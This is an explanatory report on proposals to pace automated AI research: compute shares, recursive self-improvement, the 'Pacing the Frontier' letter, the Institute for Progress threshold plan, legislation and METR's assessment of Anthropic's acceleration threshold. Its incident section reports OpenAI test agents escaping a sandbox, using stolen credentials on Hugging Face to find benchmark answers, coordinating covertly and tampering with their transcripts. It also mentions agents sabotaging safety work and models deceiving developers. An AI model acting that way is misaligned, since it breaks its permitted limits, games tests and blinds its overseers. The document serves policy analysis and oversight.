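# Targeted pacing of automated AI research: limiting the riskiest work while existing AI spreads

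## What targeted pacing means and why it is proposed

Targeted pacing is a policy proposal to limit the speed of research in which AI systems help develop better AI systems. The limit would apply to the companies that build the most capable models. They could still sell, apply and study their existing models, and the chips and staff freed by the limit would move to customers, new applications and safety work. The idea took shape after July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few smaller firms signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By December there were several competing designs, which differ over what to limit and when to start.

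### Where the chips and the people go

Frontier AI companies, whose models are among the most capable in the world, need compute (the computing power of specialised chips). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides their use of compute into three categories: inference, capabilities research and safety research. Inference is running finished models, which is how the companies serve customers. Capabilities research makes models more capable. Safety research makes them less likely to cause harm, for example by testing them or working out what happens inside them. All three use the same chips, so disputes about pacing are largely about how much compute each should get.

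Capabilities research involves much more than training. Denain and Wu (2026) show in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training run, which produces a named model, uses only a minority of research compute. The rest is used for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that are never released to the public. Companies also run their own models internally as coding and research agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists this internal inference as something to watch, because if it grows faster than inference for customers, AI may be taking over more of the research.

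Nobody outside the companies knows the exact shares. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, or roughly 60 to 40. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes 50 percent for capabilities research, 45 for customers and 5 for safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) uses a hypothetical company that puts 64 percent into capabilities research, 19 into customers and 4 into research that adds little to capabilities. The customer share differs by roughly a factor of two across these splits, but capabilities research has the largest share in all three, so a limit on it could free a lot of compute.

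Staff time is harder to count. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the weeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, partly through new hires and transfers. People and compute can also substitute for each other. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent. When a separate question asked about headcount instead, the median was 40 percent.

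### Research that feeds on itself

Automated AI research is research and development of AI systems in which AI does some or all of the work. AI currently does only part of it. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The share varied a lot by task, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Research becomes fully automated when AI runs the whole process. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of that happening by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more.

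Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process by which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next. "Full RSI" means that no human takes part. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this loop might run. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Older technologies had similar loops, since better chips help engineers design better chips, but each round of hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. A better AI model can be used in the research almost at once, and in many copies. If models reached expert level at about today's running costs, one developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands.

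Whether such a loop would speed up or fade depends on the returns to research effort, which researchers write as *r*. When *r* is below 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows, and progress fades. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the pace stays constant. Above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates, based on historical data, of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If *r* held at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

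Much depends on those two conditions, as Chan and colleagues admit. There is little data on *r*. New methods need experiments, which need compute. If the compute for experiments grows in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that no software-driven explosion can happen. Training runs can also take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. Some acceleration already seems to be under way. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found progress at Anthropic running at about twice its earlier rate, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

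### Pause, slowdown, targeted pacing

A pause halts all improvement of frontier models. The best-known proposal for one is the open letter of March 2023, which called on companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.

A general slowdown lets everything continue at a lower speed. If a government limited how many AI chips a company could add each year, the company's next training run would come later, but so would the extra capacity for a hospital or software firm that wanted to use its current model.

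Targeted pacing slows specified research without limiting other development or use. In Larsen and Dean's example, a hypothetical company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute without switching off any chips. The share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the share for research that adds little to capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count delaying the release of finished models as pacing, because capabilities inside the company keep growing at the same rate. But Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack proposals nobody made and supporters promise benefits that no mechanism would deliver. He defines it broadly as choosing how fast AI development goes, faster when security and resilience allow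 it and slower when they do not. This definition covers both a general slowdown and a narrow limit.

The narrower idea has forerunners. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter, but TIME noted that the people who ran the leading AI companies had not, and many critics called its remedy implausible. Later that year, Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* that if a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop some of its work and tell other developers, who would stop similar work until the danger was under control. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) focused on automated research itself. The risks it describes include AI agents that sabotage safety work, or that plant malicious software in the developer's systems and keep running there without permission.

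### The incident and the letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a locked test environment. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models used an unknown flaw in network software, reached a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the benchmark's solutions. They then entered Hugging Face's production systems using stolen credentials and further exploits. Roughly 1,200 agents took part in the tests, according to Chan and colleagues. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some coordinated over a makeshift message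 board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

The breach changed minds about the pace of AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast development, called it the first one he had felt "viscerally" and said that the world may have to pace AI so that society has time to harden itself. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly, state legislators called the summer's incidents a "warning shot". Momentum for a slowdown was already growing before the breach.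 Axios traces it to April, when Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and to June, when Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter, came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Its signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outgrow anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to back an international effort to develop technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

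The list opened with 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. A copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day lists 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A day later Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, gave the total as 1,224, and Willison, a software developer and blogger, later recorded 1,324. The signers are a modest share of staff: 9.8 percent of Anthropic, 3.3 percent of OpenAI and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind, according to a tally based on LinkedIn headcounts that Mowshowitz quotes. The list carries weight because of who signed it, including Pachocki; Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division; and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has since argued for pacing in his own essays. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Meta did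 not, and on the day Zhao signed, Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web reports in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*.

The letter does not call for a slowdown now, describe the pacing tools, or specify what should trigger their use. It is also unclear what would be paced. The request concerns "automated AI development", which suggests a narrow limit, but an earlier sentence refers to the lack of tools to pace "frontier-wide progress", which could mean everything. The signatories disagree too. The Decoder quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who does not know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but signed because he prefers having a plan to panicking.

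Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that addressing "emerging risks" could refer to this summer's break-outs or to the replacement of humanity, and that readers would assume the milder meaning. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous on purpose, but defends it because it let people who disagree about the danger sign the same letter. That seems to explain why so many people signed, but it also means that nobody can cite the letter as support for any particular design. Outside critics were blunter. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that the companies "could just stop", and the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait.

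### Why limit only automated research

The case for the narrow version starts from the concern that if AI does more of the research, capabilities may grow faster than people can build oversight and defences. Chan and colleagues see three dangers in that. First, attacks may advance faster than defences. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Second, humans may lose control, because fewer people in the research means fewer chances to notice a fault, and a model with the wrong goals could pass them on to the successors it helps to train. Third, power may concentrate, since a state or company could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and rivals who expect this might act first. The paper's proposed remedies include limits on how fast capabilities may grow, as InfoCom reports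 in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

Supporters then see the main danger in the loop where models improve their successors, because that work changes what the next model can do. Answering a customer's question does not make a model more capable unless the company trains on the exchange, so Larsen and Dean count the customer traffic that feeds back into training separately. Finally, most of what people gain from AI comes from using models, so limiting the loop would take little away from the public. It might even help them. Mowshowitz expects that moving resources from capabilities into safety would bring more sales and wider use of existing AI.

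The Hugging Face incident fits this argument less well than its role in the debate suggests. The agents were taking a security test, not improving a successor, and a limit on automated research would not by itself have stopped them. But the incident does show that a leading company failed to contain its own agents, or to notice in time what they were doing. OpenAI also uses agents throughout its research, so this failure is a reason to worry about giving them more of that work. The incident also shows that models can do damage outside the loop, where targeted pacing would not restrict them.

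The claim about benefits is also incomplete. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and a limit would delay those cures as well as the risks.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes a further difficulty it calls step risk, which is the danger of training a stronger model, however slowly the company gets there. Going slower reduces this danger only if somebody uses the extra time to make the next step safer. A company that cut its capabilities research and gave every freed chip to customers would reach the same dangerous model later, with only the safety research it would have done in the meantime anyway.

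## The Institute for Progress plan: conditional thresholds and reallocation

Nine days after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter came out, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a plan for what pacing could mean in US policy. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes 23 recommendations. Almost all are preparation, such as more disclosure, a better-funded government testing centre and research on verification. The plan would limit a company's research only if that research passed a danger threshold, which nobody has set yet. A shorter version appeared in two guest posts on the economist Noah Smith's blog.

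### A limit that waits for a trigger

As Fist and colleagues define it, pacing starts with specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If an activity passes its threshold, the government gives companies an incentive to move compute and staff out of it.

The freed resources could go to diffusion, which means serving more customers or building new applications. In the first blog post, Fist and Khan give the example of applied tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The resources could also go to work that makes further automation safer, including safety research on the models themselves and "societal resilience", such as using AI to fix security flaws in open-source software before attackers find them.

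The plan changes nothing below the threshold, and even above it AI might improve much faster than it does today. Fist and colleagues measure progress against the sudden gain in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos model. In the worst scenarios they consider, automated research produces a jump of that size every week or every day. A limit that prevented only this would still allow progress well above the current rate.

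A conditional plan suits the current evidence. The authors find empirical support for the claim that companies are getting close to automating their research, but think much less is known about how much this would speed up progress. Anthropic's own measurements suggest that its Mythos models are on a steeper trend than earlier ones, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August. Even full automation might only maintain the present trend. The authors hope concrete thresholds would let people who disagree about this reach a compromise.

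### What the five criteria exclude

Fist and colleagues set five criteria for any policy that the government adopts now. Each one excludes something that people have proposed or might propose:

1. The policy should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harms. By serious risks the authors mean acute threats to national security or public safety, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks or biological attacks. A halt to all frontier training would fail this test, because it would also stop work that poses no such threat.
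2. The policy should slow the diffusion of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up. This excludes a moratorium on new data centres, which Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed in Congress. It would slow AI research, but it would also withhold the chips that everyone else needs to use AI.
3. The policy should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous. An immediate cap on research fails, since the cost would be wasted if the danger never came. More money for government testing passes, because it helps with other AI risks too.
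4. The policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. That counts against relying on voluntary restraint, where the careful company slows down and the careless one overtakes it. It also counts against binding only US companies, which the authors warn could put them behind Chinese rivals.
5. The policy should not create a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. A licence for frontier research could fail here if the leading companies shaped its conditions to keep newcomers out.

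The authors themselves discuss the data-centre ban and the problem of binding only US companies. The other exclusions follow from the wording of the criteria.

Preparing for the limit meets the criteria much more easily than imposing it. Once a company passed a threshold, moving its compute would be expensive, and the money would be lost if the danger turned out not to be real. If the limit applied only in the United States, it would also put US companies at the disadvantage described in the fourth criterion. So all 23 recommendations could satisfy the criteria while the reallocation itself failed two of them. Fist, Khan and colleagues seem aware of this. In the second blog post, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they say they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides", especially if the government regulates badly.

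### The illustrative thresholds

The plan proposes no specific thresholds. A footnote describes four kinds "illustratively and not as actual proposals for thresholds", and none has a number attached, so it would be wrong to cite them as the Institute's red lines. They do show how hard it is to write a good threshold.

One option is to measure the speed of improvement. A company would pass the threshold if its models gained more than a set amount in a set time, for instance on reasoning benchmarks where the best models still score well below the maximum. This comes closest to measuring the feedback loop itself, and it could give a warning before any particular weapon exists. But the result depends heavily on the measure used. Anthropic's measurements and Epoch's index already point in different directions, so the same models might pass the threshold on one but not the other. The Institute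 for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a different proposal for federal rules, lists metrics for recursive self-improvement among the tools that do not exist yet.

A codebreaking threshold would be less ambiguous. A company would cross it if its AI developed an efficient way to break a widely deployed encryption system, such as RSA or AES, which protect much of the world's internet traffic and stored data. But this threshold would trigger late, because once the method exists, someone could steal or rediscover it. Taking chips away from research would not make the encryption secure again, though the freed staff could help replace it.

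For biological weapons, the footnote's threshold is the use of an AI system to design and manufacture an effective weapon with commercially available equipment, for less than an amount of investment that Fist and colleagues leave blank. Read literally, the threshold would be passed only after somebody had made the weapon. A workable version would need a safer proxy, such as how well a model guides people through difficult laboratory steps. Some tests of this kind already exist, and Fist and colleagues cite one in which current models significantly outperformed human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory protocols.

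A misalignment threshold could be based on a company's internal tests, or on incidents that together cause a set amount of harm over a set period. The Hugging Face breach sounds like the kind of event the threshold is for, but because Hugging Face contained it, only a low harm limit would have caught it. Counting incidents also favours companies that fail to notice their own, as OpenAI initially did.

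Three of these four thresholds concern what a model can do or has done, regardless of how its developers built it. A model could learn to break RSA in a project run entirely by humans, and limiting automated research would then be a strange remedy. Only the speed threshold is directly linked to the activity the plan would restrict, and it has the weakest measurements behind it.

### Who would write the guidelines

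Recommendation 6 would assign the work of filling these gaps to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates advanced AI. CAISI would take public input from the leading US developers, foreign AI companies, chipmakers such as Nvidia, and outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo.

CAISI's guidelines would set thresholds for unacceptable risk during automated research and include "if-then" commitments that link levels of capability or risk to safeguards or release decisions. They would also cover how much human oversight automated research needs, how agents should be monitored, which routes to better capabilities are safer, and how a company should divide its resources between capabilities and safety. They would include a plan for reallocating both researchers and chips while keeping the companies commercially viable.

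The guidelines would not be binding. Passing a threshold "would trigger consideration of efforts to reallocate resources" but would not require any reallocation. Fist and colleagues do not ask the government or the companies to commit to carrying out any particular set of guidelines, and they say that nobody needs to follow them to the letter. They see the main value in planning for the "day after" an explosion in capabilities.

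The Institute for Progress asks for no limit now because it does not think current automation justifies one. Its case for preparing anyway is partly political. If automated research caused a disaster, voters would demand action, and without a plan Congress might adopt a crude measure. The institute points out that fourteen states are considering moratoria on data centres and that New York has paused permits for the largest ones. Later events support this worry. In November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm also describes a September bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

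CAISI would need to grow to do this work. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give it at least $84 million a year, and they expect that managing a real response to automated research would take substantially more. The Institute had earlier recommended a staff of 184. Fist and colleagues also want CAISI to place its own staff inside AI companies and to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet.

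### What the law covers when a model stays inside the company

Thresholds on automated research can work only with information from inside the companies. Fist and Khan write that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. During that time, a model may be helping to build its successor while outsiders may not know the model exists.

The main law in force is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) explains. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover models the company uses only internally, but the law does not require disclosure specific to automated research. SB 53 also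 requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, who could include an employee who reasonably believes automated research is creating a catastrophic danger.

New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements for safety disclosures and incident reports, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Fist and colleagues argue that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach, although the breach involved the kind of internal model that matters here.

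Federal rules exist only as bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most developed one, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It would require developers to publish how they review risk assessments when deciding to use a model internally. They would also have to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

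*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines such an incident as theft of or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception during a designed evaluation does not count. The Hugging Face breach began in a test, so it would probably have to qualify as loss of control. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of the four triggers require no actual harm, but concludes that under the bill the government would see a lot and could still act only on large events.

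The bill was still changing in December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November. Instead, the midterm elections gave Democrats both chambers from January, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That would close much of the gap in the state laws. But by 1 December Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan had released only a summary. Any bill not passed before the new Congress convenes on 3 January lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

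The June 2026 AI Incident Reporting Act describes the relevant danger most directly. It would require reports on an internal model that shows, without prompting, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI. Fist and colleagues listed it as a pending bill in August, and Congress does not appear to have passed it since.

Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the government track AI self-improvement, which could supply some of the missing measurements. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a direct response to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, so a model used only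 for research inside its developer would not be covered.

### If a company passed a threshold

Suppose CAISI's finished guidelines include a speed threshold, which a company crosses if its best model gains as much on an agreed set of benchmarks in three months as the best models gained in the previous year. (The plan gives no numbers, so these are invented.) A company then crosses the threshold with an unreleased model, after AI agents ran most of the experiments used to develop it.

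The company would be the first to know that it had crossed the threshold, and perhaps the only one. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish how quickly their models improve and how they divide their compute, but recommend against legally requiring it. The only information they would require companies by law to publish is about risk management. The threshold would therefore depend on numbers that the company may keep to itself, unless CAISI has staff on site who can see them.

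If the news reaches Washington, officials would start to consider a reallocation. CAISI would advise them, and the Commerce Department would be the lead agency on frontier AI. According to the plan, only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy to coordinate such a shift, but it neither names the official who would decide nor sets a deadline. In the plan's worst case, a Mythos-sized jump happens every week, so a month of deliberation would allow four more.

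If the government decides that a tenth of the company's research compute should move, that would be roughly $410 million a year, assuming the company spends as much on research compute as Epoch AI estimates Anthropic did in 2025. The plan does not say how much of this should go to customers and how much to safety. If it all went to customers, the step risk described earlier would remain. The plan also does not say which experiments would have to stop. Fist and colleagues ask whether pacing should apply to research above a certain speed or to particular kinds of capability.

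The company would also need a reason to make this shift. The plan mentions "incentivizing" it but doesn't specify whether through subsidies, tax breaks, government contracts or the threat of harsher measures. It does suggest that CAISI could sign contracts with AI companies, for example to subsidise compute for their alignment teams. Paying for the whole $410 million would take almost five times CAISI's proposed budget. The actual cost might be lower, because customers would pay for the compute they received. It might also be much higher, because the company could lose its competitive position, which in this market could be worth more than the chips.

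The company could also refuse. Fist and colleagues think the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce the plan domestically, but they do not identify a law that would let the government order a company to move its compute. The FRONTIER Act would come closest. Crowell & Moring report that it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A fast rise in benchmark scores would hardly prove such a risk on its own, and an order to stop an experiment would not move the compute to a hospital or a safety team.

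The plan does not say whether only the first company to pass the threshold would have to move compute, or whether its rivals would too. If the limit applied only to the first company, the others could use the time to catch up. The plan also does not include a test for ending the reallocation. Fist and colleagues expect the safety work to allow automated research to continue, but they do not say how much safety work would be enough.

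## A threshold already in use: Anthropic's acceleration threshold and METR's investigation

Fist and colleagues did not put a number on their speed threshold, but Anthropic already has a similar threshold with one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules the company wrote for itself, sets the threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic measuring that pace, and on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold.

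### What counts as a doubling

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that there are two ways to meet the threshold. One is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think its models are close to that. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which its models improve. Under the policy, a doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline pace.

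For the second route, Anthropic compares the pace of progress both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that only hired more people or bought more chips would not qualify. The trend must also look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough by itself, because programmers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for the chips to run their experiments.

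OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of that pace is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks. At the Critical level, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

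The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches one if it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. It reaches the other if its use has made AI progress "substantially" faster than historical rates, which the framework does not quantify. A company whose rate of progress had doubled might therefore be at Anthropic's threshold, far below OpenAI's Critical level and already past Google's level for faster progress.

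### From test scores to a rate of progress

To measure progress over several years, Anthropic needs a scale that covers both weak old models and strong new ones. No single benchmark does, because old models score near zero on hard tests and new models get nearly everything right on easy ones. Anthropic therefore uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model.

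The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that school examiners also use. Each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark has a difficulty *D*. In the usual form, a model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

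The next step is to plot the scores against time and fit two straight lines, one before a chosen date and one after it. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the later slope divided by the earlier one the slope ratio. If models gained 10 points a year before the date and 19 after it (invented numbers), the ratio is 1.9. Analysts who pick the date after looking at the data will tend to find a bigger change than those who fix it in advance.

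A slope ratio cannot show why progress sped up, so someone has to estimate how much of the extra speed came from AI. METR guesses about 80 percent for Anthropic. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added about 0.72 and other causes about 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.18 times its old pace.

The threshold is ambiguous about which baseline to use. The speed-up is 1.9 relative to Anthropic's past, but about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.18) relative to what Anthropic could do today without AI. The policy mentions both kinds of baseline, so the choice between them could determine whether the company has crossed the threshold.

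### The estimates before METR's report

METR had criticised Anthropic's assessments before it got this much access. In May METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR thought the sample size and the framing of the questions made the results weak evidence. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up a lot before AI could do all of it.

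In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that progress had sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, but it believed its models had since become a key reason the faster trend continued. If the fast months of 2025 count as progress without AI, the baseline that Anthropic has to double is higher, so the threshold is harder to meet.

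The estimates then rose with each new system card, the technical document Anthropic publishes alongside a model. In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, and did not find a sustained doubling. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure was 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it was higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 therefore does not mean research sped up further between the two estimates.

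METR also re-examined the August report, this time using the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, the private report's figures imply a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the data could not have settled the question.

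### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held around fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

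METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3. This range is a judgement based on all the evidence. The index alone gives 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

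Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes one way of analysing the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

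Few people had expected a doubling. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Because the evaluators started out doubtful, it is less likely that their expectations biased them toward finding one.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but that METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. That leaves AI as the most likely main cause. This conclusion depends on METR having considered all the plausible alternatives, though, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent.

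Staff gave much higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, people using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, they had said about half that. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said in June that this almost certainly overstated the real gain.

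Interviewees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and does little work entirely alone. METR saw some signs that this would change soon. It also found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, which is relevant to the policy's condition that the trend should lead to further acceleration. But METR changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it received more data, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

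METR's estimate of the acceleration may be too high because the index favours tasks with easily checked answers, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It could instead be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, and because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

The public cannot assess most of this evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR's full report was about 100 pages long. METR says readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

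### Had Anthropic crossed?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, compared the report with Anthropic's policy. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, she wrote that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed". This is her own reading, and METR's report leaves much more room for doubt. Her reading is easy to defend if the baseline is Anthropic's past pace and a central estimate of "around twice" is enough. A reader who wanted to be 95 percent sure of a doubling would reach the opposite conclusion from the same data.

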